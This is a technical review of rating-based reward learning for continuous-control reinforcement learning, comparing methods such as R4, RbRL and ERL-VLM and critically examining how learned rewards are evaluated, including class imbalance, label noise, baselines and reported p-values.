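Rebalancing is riskier when some grades are wrong. Suppose the rater mistakes 10% of the bad clips for neutral ones. The neutral class then contains its own five clips and nine bad ones. The nine mislabeled clips are only 9% of the dataset, but R4 draws one of them as its "neutral" example 64% of the time (9 of 14). In those draws, the loss trains the model to rank one bad clip above another.

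If a fraction $e$ of the $N_0$ clips in the lower class moves up into a class with $N_1$ correct clips, the share of wrong clips in the upper class is

$$\frac{eN_0}{eN_0 + N_1}$$

With 33 clips in each class, the same 10% error rate means that only 9% of the clips rated as upper class are wrong. With 90 bad clips and 5 good ones, keeping that share below 10% would require the rater to misjudge fewer than 0.6% of the bad clips.

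Random errors like these narrow the difference between R4's average targets for the two classes, but may not reverse their order. Systematic errors do more harm. If the robot lurches forward before falling in all nine misjudged clips, and the rater mistook the lurch for a hop, the model can learn to reward lurching.

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 with wrong labels by moving randomly chosen trajectories up or down one class. Their dataset had equal numbers of trajectories in each class, so the number wrongly moved into a middle class stayed in proportion to that class's size. The test therefore provides little evidence about how R4 handles errors when one class is 18 times as large as another.

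With a fixed dataset, the rater can guard against errors by grading some clips twice. After the first round, 19 clips have a grade of neutral or good. The rater can grade these again, and the program can drop any clip whose two grades differ. This takes only 19 extra ratings, and if the errors are independent, about one of the nine misjudged clips will remain. Regrading helps much less if the rater makes the same mistake both times.

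### Ratings from a vision-language model

The most direct test of rebalancing comes from ERL-VLM, the method in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*. The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, as the rater. They gave it a task description, asked it to analyse what it saw, and then asked for a grade such as "bad", "average" or "good".

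Their main experiments used MetaWorld, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The arm had to sweep a puck into a hole, pull open a drawer or kick a ball into a goal. Feedback was collected online. Every 5,000 steps, the program sampled 50 images from the agent's experience and had Gemini rate them, up to a total of 10,000. It then updated the reward model and recomputed the stored rewards, while SAC kept training the policy in the simulator.

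Each MetaWorld rating covered a single image, which made the task easier than learning from graded trajectories because the reward model didn't have to divide a grade among many steps. The single-image ratings also show how uneven the grades within one successful attempt can be, since the drawer stays shut until near the end.

ERL-VLM makes three changes to RbRL. It uses stratified sampling so that every batch contains all the classes, it weights the loss by class frequency, and it replaces cross-entropy with mean absolute error. The first two changes could correct the same imbalance twice. If each batch contains equal numbers from each class and the weights are inversely proportional to class sizes in the whole dataset, a good clip in the 90/5/5 example counts 324 times as much as a bad one. The paper doesn't specify the weights or the exact batch composition, so the actual correction may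 be milder.

The researchers blame the instability of RbRL partly on batches that contain only one class. But their batches hold 512 ratings, so they would almost never miss a class that makes up 5% of the data. A class would have to make up less than about 0.5% of the ratings for 10% of batches to miss it. Very early in training, Gemini may not have used one of the grades at all, in which case no sampling method could supply examples of it. Narrow intervals may therefore explain more of the instability than missing classes do.

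The third change addresses wrong labels. If $P_c$ is the predicted probability of the assigned class, and $P_i$ the probability of each other class, the absolute error for one example is

$$|1 - P_c| + \sum_{i \ne c} P_i = 2(1 - P_c)$$

Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $2P_c$, so an example has less influence when the model gives its label a low probability. This helps when the label is wrong, but it also weakens the signal from rare, correctly labelled examples that the model doesn't yet predict well. Rebalancing can partly offset this.

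To find out which changes mattered, the researchers compared four versions on the MetaWorld tasks.

| Version | Sampling and weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original RbRL | Uniform, no weights | Cross-entropy |
| Without absolute error | Stratified and weighted | Cross-entropy |
| Without rebalancing | Uniform, no weights | Absolute error |
| Full ERL-VLM | Stratified and weighted | Absolute error |

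They report that all the changes helped. The absolute error gave the largest improvement over the original, and rebalancing helped most on the puck and drawer tasks. They show the results only as learning curves, so the size of each gain is uncertain. Each point on a curve averages three runs of ten test episodes, so at a success rate of 50%, episode sampling alone gives a standard error of 9 percentage points. They also add or remove stratified sampling and loss weights together, so the comparison can't show whether one of them would have been enough.

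The large gain from the absolute error is puzzling. The printed class-probability formula omits the constant $k$, which is the same as setting it to 1. With three equal intervals, the probability of the assigned class then lies between 0.22 and 0.43. The least plausible label therefore has about half the weight of the most plausible one, so the two losses should train similar models. The code may use a larger $k$, or the gain may be partly due to chance.

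The labels were certainly noisy. The researchers had Gemini rate the same expert trajectories ten times and compared its grades with whether the task was complete. Accuracy was 90% for the puck, 65% for the drawer and 66.8% for the ball. It varied by about 4 percentage points between repeats, which the researchers take as a sign that inconsistencies are minor. But a rater that erred randomly and independently on each image, with a 35% chance of error, would vary by that much over about 160 images. The small variation therefore doesn't show whether Gemini repeats the same errors, and so whether asking it twice would help.

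They also tried label smoothing, which spreads 10% of each label's probability evenly over the classes, but it didn't help on the drawer task. The best number of classes was two for the puck, which is either in the hole or not, and three for the drawer, which can be partly open. Four classes worsened results on both tasks, probably because Gemini's grades became less consistent.

ERL-VLM did better than the other methods on six of seven types of task. Four of the seven came from ALFRED, a simulated household where an agent follows written instructions such as picking up a mug. The share of "good" ratings there stayed almost constant during training, because only the last steps of a successful attempt earned one. A rival method that asked Gemini for pairwise preferences nearly failed in ALFRED with the same budget of 1,500 queries. But the two methods didn't get the same amount of feedback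 per query, because ERL-VLM asked for a grade for every transition in a clip, while a preference query returned one answer for two clips.

A separate test on a real robot arm was fully offline. People operated the arm remotely to record 50 demonstrations of each task, Gemini rated the recordings, and an algorithm called Implicit Q-Learning trained the policy from the stored data. The resulting policy opened a drawer in 60% of attempts, compared with 37% when the only reward came at the last step of each demonstration and 23% when the robot just imitated the demonstrations. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison of the four versions on the robot, so the benefit of rebalancing remains untested with offline ratings.

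### Choosing where one grade ends and the next begins

With simulated ratings, the experimenter can create or remove an imbalance by moving the return thresholds that separate the grades. Suppose 90 of 100 trajectories have returns spread evenly between 0 and 300, five between 300 and 600, and five between 600 and 900. The table shows three ways of dividing them into grades.

| Method | Thresholds | Class sizes | Pairs in a known order |
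|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width | 300, 600 | 90, 5, 5 | 925 |
| Equal count | 110, 220 | 33, 33, 34 | 3,333 |
| Set by hand | 100, 200, 300, 600 | 30, 30, 30, 5, 5 | 3,625 |

Equal-width bins treat equal differences in return as equally important, but they put all the poor trajectories in one class. White and colleagues used them for simulated ratings, setting the bin width to the largest possible return of a segment divided by the number of classes. When more classes made the results worse on Quadruped, they suspected that the thresholds were the cause. Extra classes at the top of the range can stay empty for a long time if the agent rarely earns returns that high.

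Equal-count bins remove the imbalance and order many more pairs of trajectories. But the top class now contains 24 trajectories with returns between 220 and 300 as well as the ten best ones. A trajectory with a return of 250 gets the same grade as one with 900, so the reward model can no longer learn from the ratings which behaviour is excellent. With equal-count bins, grades also depend on the rest of the dataset, so adding better trajectories would lower the grades of the old ones.

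The hand-set thresholds in the table keep the best trajectories separate and distinguish between poor ones. They don't add good examples, so the two top classes still have five trajectories each. With R4, the thresholds also give more weight to the poorest 90 trajectories, which supply three of the five in each draw, compared with one of three under equal-width bins.

Kharyal and colleagues set their thresholds by hand for the online experiments. On Walker's walking task, the program used 16 classes for the first 40 ratings. The thresholds were 10 apart up to a return of 60, and the gaps then widened in stages to 200 at the top of the scale, which ended at 1,000. Half of the classes covered returns below 100, where an untrained agent is likely to score. Ten equal-width classes would have put all of those returns in the lowest class. Later, the program merged some of the bottom classes, leaving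 three below 100 and ten in total.

The thresholds for other tasks were even more specific. When Walker only had to stand, four of the 13 initial classes covered the narrow range of returns from 130 to 170. For Humanoid, a simulated human body that had to stand up, the lowest class ended at a return of 0.01. Someone who sets thresholds this precisely probably knows what returns a beginner tends to get, which is possible on a benchmark but not in a task without a reward function. If the RbRL baseline kept its usual equal-width bins in these experiments, some of R4's advantage may also have come from the thresholds rather than its loss.

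A human rater has no list of returns, but the descriptions of the grades have a similar effect. For Hopper, a scale with separate grades for falling at once and standing briefly splits up trajectories that would otherwise all be rated "bad". Finer grades of failure help most when most of the trajectories are failures, provided the rater can reliably tell the grades apart.

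## How is a learned reward tested on continuous control tasks?

A reward model with a low training loss agrees with the grades in its dataset, but a robot trained on its rewards may still fail to hop. Researchers test whether the rewards produce the intended behavior in three main ways.

| Test | What researchers do | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Train a new agent in the simulator on the learned reward and score it by the environment reward | The task may pay well for mere survival |
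| Relabelling | Put the learned reward on every step of a stored dataset and run offline reinforcement learning | The stored behaviour may be so good that almost any reward works |
| Direct comparison | Measure how well the learned reward and the environment reward agree on recorded trajectories | The learned reward may be wrong about behaviour that nobody recorded |

### Training a new agent in the simulator

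Kharyal and colleagues repeat the retraining test with five random seeds and report two scores. The final return is the average environment return over the last 100 episodes. The area under the learning curve adds up the environment returns throughout training, so it also depends on how quickly the agent learns. Suppose two agents' returns rise linearly from 0 to 700 and then stay there until episode 1,000. If one agent reaches 700 after 200 episodes and the other after 800, they have the same final return, but their average returns over training are 630 and 420.

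Retraining is a demanding test because the agent learns to reach states that the reward model overrates, and its environment return is then low.

A low return can also have other causes. SAC sometimes fails even with a good reward, and multiplying a reward by 10 can change how well SAC learns, although it doesn't change which policy has the highest return. Kharyal and colleagues include an agent trained on the environment reward, which shows what SAC can achieve on the task.

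They don't include an agent trained on a constant reward, which would show how much of the score comes from survival. In Inverted Double Pendulum, the environment reward is about 10 points for every step the poles stay up, minus small penalties. An agent that received 1 point per step until the poles fell would have nearly the same goal, so a high score may show only that the reward model gives a positive reward for staying up. Reacher and HalfCheetah are better tests because their episodes have a fixed length, so every policy earns the same total from a constant reward. Shin and colleagues cite work by Freire and colleagues in which a constant reward of +1 or -1 was often enough to imitate a trained policy.

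### Relabelling a stored dataset

The relabelling test needs no interaction for training, but researchers still run the finished policy in the simulator to score it.

Many of these tests use D4RL, a 2020 collection of stored data for standard tasks. Its datasets for simulated robots differ mainly in the skill of the policy that produced them. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one and "expert" data from a fully trained one. "Medium-replay" data contain everything an agent did in training until it reached the medium level, and "medium-expert" data combine medium and expert data.

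Shin and colleagues ran their check with zero and constant rewards on D4RL. The constant was the dataset's average reward. The table shows some of their results, averaged over three runs, with Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR), an offline algorithm.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | -286 | 2.5% |
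| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, expert | 572 | 617 | 428 | 18 | 0% |
| Maze2D, U-shaped | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| Maze2D, medium-sized | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| Traffic merging, random | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 | 57.7% |

The last column compares the true reward with the three alternatives beside it. It divides the true reward's lead over the best alternative by its lead over the worst, and counts a negative lead as zero. Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% and kept five of the 17 datasets for testing learned rewards. In the two mazes, a ball travels between random places, so copying the recorded movement doesn't bring the ball to the goal.

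Comparison with these baselines changes how a learned reward's score should be interpreted. Shin and colleagues also trained policies on rewards learned from preferences, and rescaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the true reward gets 100. On medium Hopper data, their main method scored 93.6, lower than the average reward's 103.6. In the medium-sized maze, the method scored 86.4 while the zero and average rewards both scored below 0, so the learned reward clearly helped there.

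The check can mislead when an algorithm learns badly from the true reward, because a tie with a constant reward may then reflect the algorithm more than the dataset. Random HalfCheetah data only just reach the threshold, with a return of 11 for the true reward and -48 for zero reward. Medium data gave over 4,000 on the same task, so the agent learned very little from random data even with the true reward. AWR also did worse on expert Hopper data than on medium data.

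### Why a constant reward can be enough

Part of the explanation lies in how AWR works. It trains the policy to copy the recorded actions, but gives each one a weight of

$$\exp\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $R$ is the return that followed the action, $V(s)$ is the average return from that state, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights vary. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V(s)$ are both zero and every weight is 1. The algorithm then simply imitates the data, which works well when the data are good.

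A constant reward above zero adds information if the recordings differ in length. With 1 point per step, an action taken 200 steps before a fall has a higher return than one taken 20 steps before, so AWR copies it more. This length shortcut fits the results on random Hopper data, where training with the average reward gave a return of 129.8, compared with 29.1 for zero reward and 123.3 for the true reward. On medium HalfCheetah data, where all recordings have the same length, the returns from average and zero reward differed by about 2%.

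Imitation doesn't explain every case, though. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) compared five offline algorithms, training about 16,000 agents with the true reward and three wrong ones: zero, random numbers, and the true reward with its sign reversed. On some Hopper datasets, agents with wrong rewards did much better than the recorded behaviour and better than imitation. A few did better than agents with the true reward.

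Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism together with the way people collect data. A pessimistic offline algorithm gives a low value to actions that the data don't contain. In Hopper, the recording stops when the robot falls, so the data contain no states after a fall. An agent that avoids unrecorded states therefore has to stay upright, whatever its reward. They call this tendency a survival instinct. They removed the final transition of each fall from the Hopper and Walker2d data before training on wrong rewards, so explicit end-of-episode signals can't explain the result.

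A small grid with a key and some lava illustrates the idea. Recordings ended early if the agent touched the lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. Imitation failed on these data, but a pessimistic algorithm reached the key with each of the three wrong rewards.

Their theory describes such an algorithm as solving a constrained problem. For any reward $\tilde r$ in the data, it approximately finds

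$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to } \pi \text{ staying within the recorded states and actions}$$

If every policy that meets the constraint is nearly optimal for the true task, the reward labels hardly matter. Li and colleagues call such data positively biased. To estimate the bias, they divide the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the worst result from the three wrong rewards. With a best return of 100, the estimate is 5 if the worst result is 80 and 1.25 if it is 20. They recommend testing offline algorithms on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to separate what an algorithm gains by maximising reward from what it gains through the survival instinct and biased data.

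The bias depends on the dataset. The Hopper and Walker2d medium-replay datasets contain many kinds of behaviour, so a policy can stay within the data in many ways, and policies trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained on the true reward. In HalfCheetah, nothing ends an episode early, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

Whether a dataset can be used to tell good rewards from bad ones also depends on the algorithm, so this last result need not conflict with Shin and colleagues' finding that the reward hardly mattered on HalfCheetah data. In their experiment, AWR did only 5% better with the true reward than with a zero reward on medium data, so it gained little over imitation. With TD3+BC, the algorithm in *TROFI*, the true reward scored 48.2 on the medium dataset and imitation scored 36.6.

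### Datasets that need a good reward

Choi and colleagues built new datasets because a policy can score well on D4RL even when trained with wrong rewards. They used tabletop tasks from MetaWorld and locomotion tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. Their main datasets come from the replay buffers of agents in training and so cover a wide range of behaviour. The table shows how often policies trained with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) completed four MetaWorld tasks. "Standard pairwise" is a reward model fitted to 1,000 separate comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. LiRE, Choi and colleagues' ranked-list method, uses the same number of comparisons.

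| Task | True reward | Standard pairwise | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button from above | 88% | 9% | 83% |
| Close a box | 93% | 17% | 89% |
| Press a button behind a wall | 56% | 1% | 81% |
| Open a drawer | 100% | 96% | 100% |

On the first three tasks, a poor reward model leads to a poor policy, so a high score is evidence of a good reward. The drawer-opening task doesn't distinguish the two models. The choice of task alone doesn't guarantee a useful test. Li and colleagues also used MetaWorld, but collected their data from scripted policies with and without added noise. In their experiments, training on wrong rewards often worked as well as imitation or better.

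The control-suite datasets are harder. On Walker's walking task, LiRE reached a return of 822, close to the 840 obtained with the true reward. On the humanoid walking task, it reached only 104 with 500 comparisons, compared with 251 for the true reward.

### TROFI and its baselines

*TROFI* runs the relabelling test with rewards learned from ranked trajectories, and includes imitation and a constant zero reward as baselines. A program ranked the trajectories by their environment return. The table gives normalised scores averaged over five runs. For the D4RL datasets, 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert.

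| Dataset | Imitation | Zero reward | True reward | TROFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 30.0 | 36.5 | 59.3 | 80.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.6 | 26.8 | 48.2 | 55.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 8.3 | 25.7 | 78.1 | 52.7 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 105.2 | 10.9 | 96.2 | 96.1 |
| 3D video game | 33.8 | 33.1 | 34.4 | 34.5 |

On the medium Hopper and HalfCheetah data, the learned reward beats both baselines, zero reward and imitation, by a wide margin. On the expert HalfCheetah data, the learned reward looks just as strong against zero reward, but imitation does better. Reporting only one baseline could therefore lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion.

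The zero reward probably does so badly on expert data because of how TD3+BC scales its value estimates. The algorithm maximises estimated value while staying close to the recorded actions, and it divides the value estimates by their average size. If every reward is zero, the estimates consist only of the network's errors. Dividing by their tiny average size makes these errors large enough to pull the policy away from the expert's actions. TD3+BC can therefore do worse than imitation when the reward is zero, whereas AWR reduces to imitation.

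In the video game, an agent had to navigate a city. Imitation and the zero reward both scored within 1.5 points of the learned reward, so this dataset can't show much about the learned reward. *TROFI* presents the result as a demonstration that human rankings can replace a complex hand-written reward, but a program did the ranking.

The overall comparison with the true reward is also generous to the learned reward, because the main results use the best share of ranked trajectories for each dataset. The researchers tried ranking 5%, 10%, 50% or all of the trajectories. Picking the best share for each of the 12 D4RL datasets gives an average score of 84.8, compared with 82.7 for the true reward. Using the same share for every dataset gives an average between 80.0 and 82.3, which is still close to the true reward. Someone without an environment reward couldn't pick the best share this way, because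 they would have no scores to compare.

A learned reward can still outperform the true one on an individual dataset. *TROFI* suggests this is because some rewards make it easier for the offline algorithm to estimate future reward from fixed data. On medium HalfCheetah data, the correlation between the estimated values and the actual discounted rewards was 0.56 with the learned reward and 0.14 with the true one. Rescaling the true reward to resemble the learned one improved the policy, although rescaling shouldn't change which policy is best. The relabelling test therefore measures both how well a reward describes the task and how easily an algorithm can learn from it.

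These three studies of learned rewards used comparisons or rankings, but the robot-arm experiment in the ERL-VLM study used graded ratings with an offline algorithm, IQL. Its policy opened a drawer more than twice as often as one trained by imitation. The experiment did not include a zero-reward check, but imitation can roughly substitute for one because IQL, like AWR, gives every recorded action the same weight when the reward is zero. The gap between the two policies therefore suggests that the ratings helped.

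### Comparing two rewards without a policy

Direct comparison avoids the cost and randomness of training a policy. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how similarly two rewards rank a set of trajectories. If there are no ties, it is

$$\text{TAC} = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

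A TAC of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and -1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the two rewards give four trajectories these returns:

| Trajectory | Environment return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 7 |
| B | 600 | 9 |
| C | 300 | 4 |
| D | 50 | 1 |

Four trajectories form six pairs. The rewards order only one pair, A and B, differently, so the TAC is $(5 - 1)/6 = 0.67$. The scale of the predicted returns does not affect the TAC.

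The position of the mistake doesn't affect the TAC either. If the model had swapped C and D instead of A and B, the TAC would still be 0.67. But an agent that learns to behave like the trajectory with the highest predicted return would earn 900 if the model swaps C and D, and only 600 if it swaps A and B.

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave et al., 2021) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares rewards for single transitions instead of whole trajectories. EPIC first removes differences due to potential shaping, which adds a bonus when the agent enters certain states and subtracts it when the agent leaves them. Such bonuses don't affect which policy is best. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it into a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is 0 for equivalent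 rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

Both measures depend on which behaviour the researcher chooses for the comparison. TAC also does not measure how a reward divides a return among steps. A reward that gives the correct total only at the last step of each trajectory has a TAC of 1, but it may be very hard for an agent to learn from.

### When alignment and return disagree

Kharyal and colleagues report TAC and final returns for three tasks with online feedback. Besides R4 and RbRL, they tested three methods that learn from pairwise preferences. PEBBLE recomputes the rewards of stored experience after each update of the reward model, SURF adds artificially varied training examples, and QPA collects preferences on behaviour close to the current policy's. Each cell gives the TAC, then the final return.

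| Method | Walker, walk | Cheetah, run | Humanoid, stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.47, 246 | 0.88, 464 | 0.35, 30 |
| SURF | 0.54, 367 | 0.84, 496 | 0.16, 5 |
| QPA | 0.65, 627 | 0.81, 502 | 0.15, 6 |
| RbRL | 0.26, 77 | 0.02, 111 | -0.01, 5 |
| R4 | 0.72, 737 | 0.60, 748 | 0.63, 537 |

For Walker, the two measures rank all five methods in the same order. For Cheetah, both rank RbRL last but put the other four in exactly opposite orders. PEBBLE's reward ranks about 94% of pairs correctly and R4's about 80%, yet the return of R4's policy is 61% higher. The three preference methods differ little in return compared with the variation between runs, so the main puzzle is why R4 has a higher return despite its less accurate reward.

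The choice of trajectories could explain much of it. Kharyal and colleagues computed TAC on the trajectories from training. If they used each method's own run, as they did for their scatter plots, the methods were scored on different trajectories. An agent that learns fast soon produces many good trajectories with nearly equal returns, which are hard to rank. Suppose a run has 100 trajectories, 40 from a period of steady improvement and 60 from a plateau. A reward model that orders pairs within the plateau at random and all other pairs correctly would have a TAC of about 0.64. The same model would score 1 on a run that kept improving until the end.

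R4's ratings also provided little signal for separating such trajectories. By the end of training, its simulated rater put all Cheetah returns between 600 and 800 in one class. R4 ignores the order within a class, which lowers its TAC but may do little harm to a policy that already earns more than 700.

The reward model also changes during online training. The final model can rank old trajectories well even if earlier versions trained the agent toward the wrong behavior. R4 collected more of its feedback early, which may have given the agent a better start. If so, part of R4's advantage in return comes from the feedback schedule rather than the quality of the final reward.

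PEBBLE's reward might instead be wrong in a few important places. If it overrates an awkward gait, the agent may settle into that gait. The TAC could still be high because the reward correctly orders many pairs of slow and very slow runs. The published averages can't distinguish between these explanations. Computing TAC for all five final rewards on one shared set of trajectories, including the best from every method, would remove the first explanation. Training new agents on the frozen final rewards would remove the effect of earlier versions of the reward.

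### Scoring with the reward that produced the ratings

Experiments with simulated ratings use the environment reward both to assign the ratings and to evaluate the policy. TAC also uses it as the standard. A high score therefore shows that a method can recover a known reward from coarse information about it, but not that ratings capture what people want. These experiments are useful for comparing loss functions because every method has the same target.

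The methods' central assumption is that a trajectory with a better grade always has a higher return. In the experiment, a program assigns grades by return thresholds, which guarantees that this assumption holds. The experiment therefore cannot test whether it holds for grades given by people.

Mistakes in the environment reward also go unnoticed. Suppose HalfCheetah learns to slide forward quickly on its back. The environment reward depends mainly on speed, so the grading program gives the slide a high grade, the reward model learns to reward it, and the final score is high. A person might have rated the slide as bad. If a person supplied the ratings and the agent learned to run upright but more slowly, the final score would fall even though the method had done what the rater asked.

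This circularity can also affect the choice of settings. R4's offline experiments used 15,000 reward updates for Reacher, 3,000 for Inverted Double Pendulum and 1,000 for HalfCheetah. A user with only ratings couldn't choose these numbers by checking the environment return and would need another criterion, such as the loss on ratings held back from training.

Evaluation is less circular when policies are scored by a different measure from the one used to generate the labels. Choi and colleagues simulated preferences from the MetaWorld reward but scored policies by how often they completed the task. On the task with a button behind a wall, the policy trained on the MetaWorld reward itself succeeded less often than LiRE's, so even that reward is an imperfect guide to success.

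Shin and colleagues used a modified CartPole task, in which a cart carries a hinged pole and episodes last 200 steps, and counted the steps on which the desired behaviour occurred. In the random recordings, the pole was upright with the cart in view for 23 steps on average. A policy trained on preferences for balancing raised this to 111. They trained another policy from the same recordings to spin the pole anticlockwise, and it did so for 190 steps, compared with 72 in the recordings. Since both policies were trained from the same recordings, the learned reward must have caused the difference in their behaviour.

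The researchers also asked six people to teach an agent to reach a goal in the medium-sized maze. Training on the participants' preferences gave a score of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for training on the true reward. The environment reward didn't generate these labels, so using it to score the agent isn't circular. It is a fair score only because the participants had the same goal as the benchmark. A second task, orbiting a maze, had no such reward, so the researchers judged the policies by the paths they traced.

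## How well do rewards learned from simulated ratings perform?

The offline experiment by Kharyal and colleagues is the most direct comparison of two rating losses. R4 and RbRL learned from the same kind of fixed dataset under the same training procedure, so they differed mainly in their loss. The feedback was offline, but the agents still learned in a simulator.

### R4 against RbRL with offline feedback

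A program graded trajectories from a SAC agent's training, using four classes for Reacher and Inverted Double Pendulum and six for HalfCheetah, with the same number of trajectories in each class. The reward models had a single hidden layer, with 10 units for the first two tasks and 100 for HalfCheetah. The researchers then trained a new SAC agent on each learned reward, with five random seeds per method.

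The table gives means and standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two methods were equally good.

| Task | Measure | R4 | RbRL | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | Final return | -19.9 ± 3.5 | -39.1 ± 13.0 | 0.040 |
| Reacher | Area under the curve | -10,331 ± 1,449 | -18,864 ± 6,327 | 0.053 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | Final return | 9,212 ± 273 | 8,486 ± 1,240 | 0.311 |
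| Inverted Double Pendulum | Area under the curve | 441,943 ± 58,657 | 206,677 ± 82,617 | 0.002 |
| HalfCheetah | Final return | 3,638 ± 1,116 | 1,746 ± 1,380 | 0.067 |
| HalfCheetah | Area under the curve | 282,021 ± 98,623 | 75,385 ± 90,477 | 0.015 |

R4 has the better average in all six rows. But the text of the ICML version claims p < 0.03 in every task, and neither of Reacher's p-values is that low. For the other two tasks, the claim holds only for the area under the curve. An earlier version claimed p < 0.05 for Reacher's final return and for learning speed on the other two tasks, which matches the table.

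Running six tests also makes it more likely that at least one will produce a low p-value by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0083 here. Only the result for area under the curve on Inverted Double Pendulum is significant at that threshold, and the same is true under Holm's less strict version of the correction. Kharyal and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction to their online experiments but not to these.

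Treating the six rows as separate tests is somewhat strict, since both measures for a task come from the same runs. We can instead combine the three p-values for each measure with Fisher's method, which pools independent experiments. The combined p-value is about 0.0002 for the area under the curve and 0.03 for final return. This is good evidence that R4's rewards trained agents faster on at least one task, and weaker evidence that the agents had higher returns at the end of training.

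### How good the policies were

R4's policies weren't necessarily good, even when they outperformed RbRL's. On Reacher, the average R4 agent had a return of -19.9 over 50 steps, which is worse than the average of -13.3 for the trajectories that the researchers collected for people to rate. The best of those trajectories had a return of -2.9.

The Reacher reward subtracts both the distance to the target and the squared torques. The arm's tip can't be more than about 0.4 from the target, so distance alone can't explain RbRL's average reward of -0.78 per step. Its agents must have lost a lot of reward by using large torques. Some of R4's lead may therefore come from gentler movement rather than more accurate reaching.

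On Inverted Double Pendulum, both methods usually kept the poles up for most of the episode. The maximum return is a little below 10,000, which leaves little room for a difference in final return. This is also the task where a positive reward for every step is closest to the environment reward, so the only result that remains significant after correction comes from the task where a reward model has the least to learn.

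R4's agents may have learned faster than RbRL's partly because their rewards were larger, unless the researchers rescaled the rewards before training. SAC is sensitive to reward size, and R4's loss reaches zero only once neighbouring classes are at least 1 apart in predicted return, while RbRL's loss doesn't depend on reward size. Repeating the runs with both sets of rewards scaled to the same average size would test this explanation.

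HalfCheetah is the most informative of the three tasks because its episodes have a fixed length and the agent earns no reward for surviving. R4's final return there was about twice RbRL's, but both varied widely between runs. For rough comparison, Shin and colleagues trained an offline agent with the true reward on data from a partly trained policy, and it reached a return of about 4,100.

Kharyal and colleagues show only a learning curve for the agent trained on the environment reward and leave that agent out of the statistical tests, so their tables don't give the share of the achievable return that R4 recovered.

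### The online results are less certain than they look

The same researchers compared R4 with RbRL and three preference methods on six tasks with online feedback, again from a simulated rater. R4 had much higher final returns than RbRL on four of them. The two methods were close on the Quadruped tasks, where R4 scored 501 to RbRL's 438 on walking and 451 to RbRL's 467 on running.

The reported p-values for final return are too low for five runs per method. On the Walker walking task, R4 scored 737 ± 173 and QPA, the best preference method on that task, scored 627 ± 199. With five independent results per method, that gap gives a p-value of about 0.4, but the paper reports 0.005. A p-value that low would require about 50 independent results per method, as would those reported for Quadruped. The test probably counted ten episodes from each run as independent results, although all ten came from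 an agent trained on the same learned reward.

The p-values for the area under the curve are consistent with five runs. At the researchers' corrected threshold of 0.0125, R4 learned significantly faster than RbRL on three tasks, but it learned significantly faster than all four methods it was compared with only on the Humanoid standing task.

R4 also used its own feedback schedule and way of choosing trajectories in these experiments. Without either, it did about as well on two of the three tasks the researchers checked. The other methods did about the same or worse when given R4's schedule. These additions therefore don't seem to explain most of R4's lead, though its finer rating classes for poor behaviour might.

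### Ratings with errors

Kharyal and colleagues tested the effect of wrong grades by moving randomly chosen trajectories up or down one class, using offline feedback on Inverted Double Pendulum. R4 performed worse as the share of moved trajectories rose, but with 80% moved, it did about as well as RbRL did with 10% moved.

Errors of this kind are unusually easy to average out. Suppose an error that would move a grade off the scale has no effect, so a trajectory in the lowest class can't drop further. With four equal classes and 80% noise, the grades are then distributed as follows.

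| True class | Graded 0 | Graded 1 | Graded 2 | Graded 3 | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0.4 |
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.6 |

Three fifths of the grades are wrong, but the averages are still in the right order, and would be even at 100% noise (0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5). Each grade also has as many trajectories as before, so drawing one trajectory per grade doesn't distort the averages. A reward model with 10 hidden units can't memorise individual grades, so it has to average over similar trajectories, as R4 requires.

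RbRL's failure at 10% is more surprising. The average pull on a trajectory depends on the average midpoint of the classes assigned to it, according to the slope formula for RbRL's class probabilities. Small symmetric errors shouldn't reverse the order of those averages either. The cause may be the rescaling or the choice of the noise constant $k$. The published offline settings include R4's regularisation strength but no value for $k$. The test shows only that this version of RbRL was fragile on this task, not that fitting classes is always fragile.

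The task also matters because it requires little more than a positive reward for staying up, and long runs still get higher average grades than short ones at 80% noise. A similar test on HalfCheetah would require the model to learn more than the value of survival. The researchers also didn't test ratings that were off by two or more classes, or systematic errors, such as a rater always overrating vigorous movement.

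### How many classes should the scale have?

If a rater makes no mistakes, more classes mean more information, but the gain shrinks quickly. With $n$ classes of equal size, the grades determine the order of about $1 - 1/n$ of all pairs. This is 50% for two classes, 75% for four, 83% for six and 90% for ten. The experiments give mixed results on whether the extra information helps.

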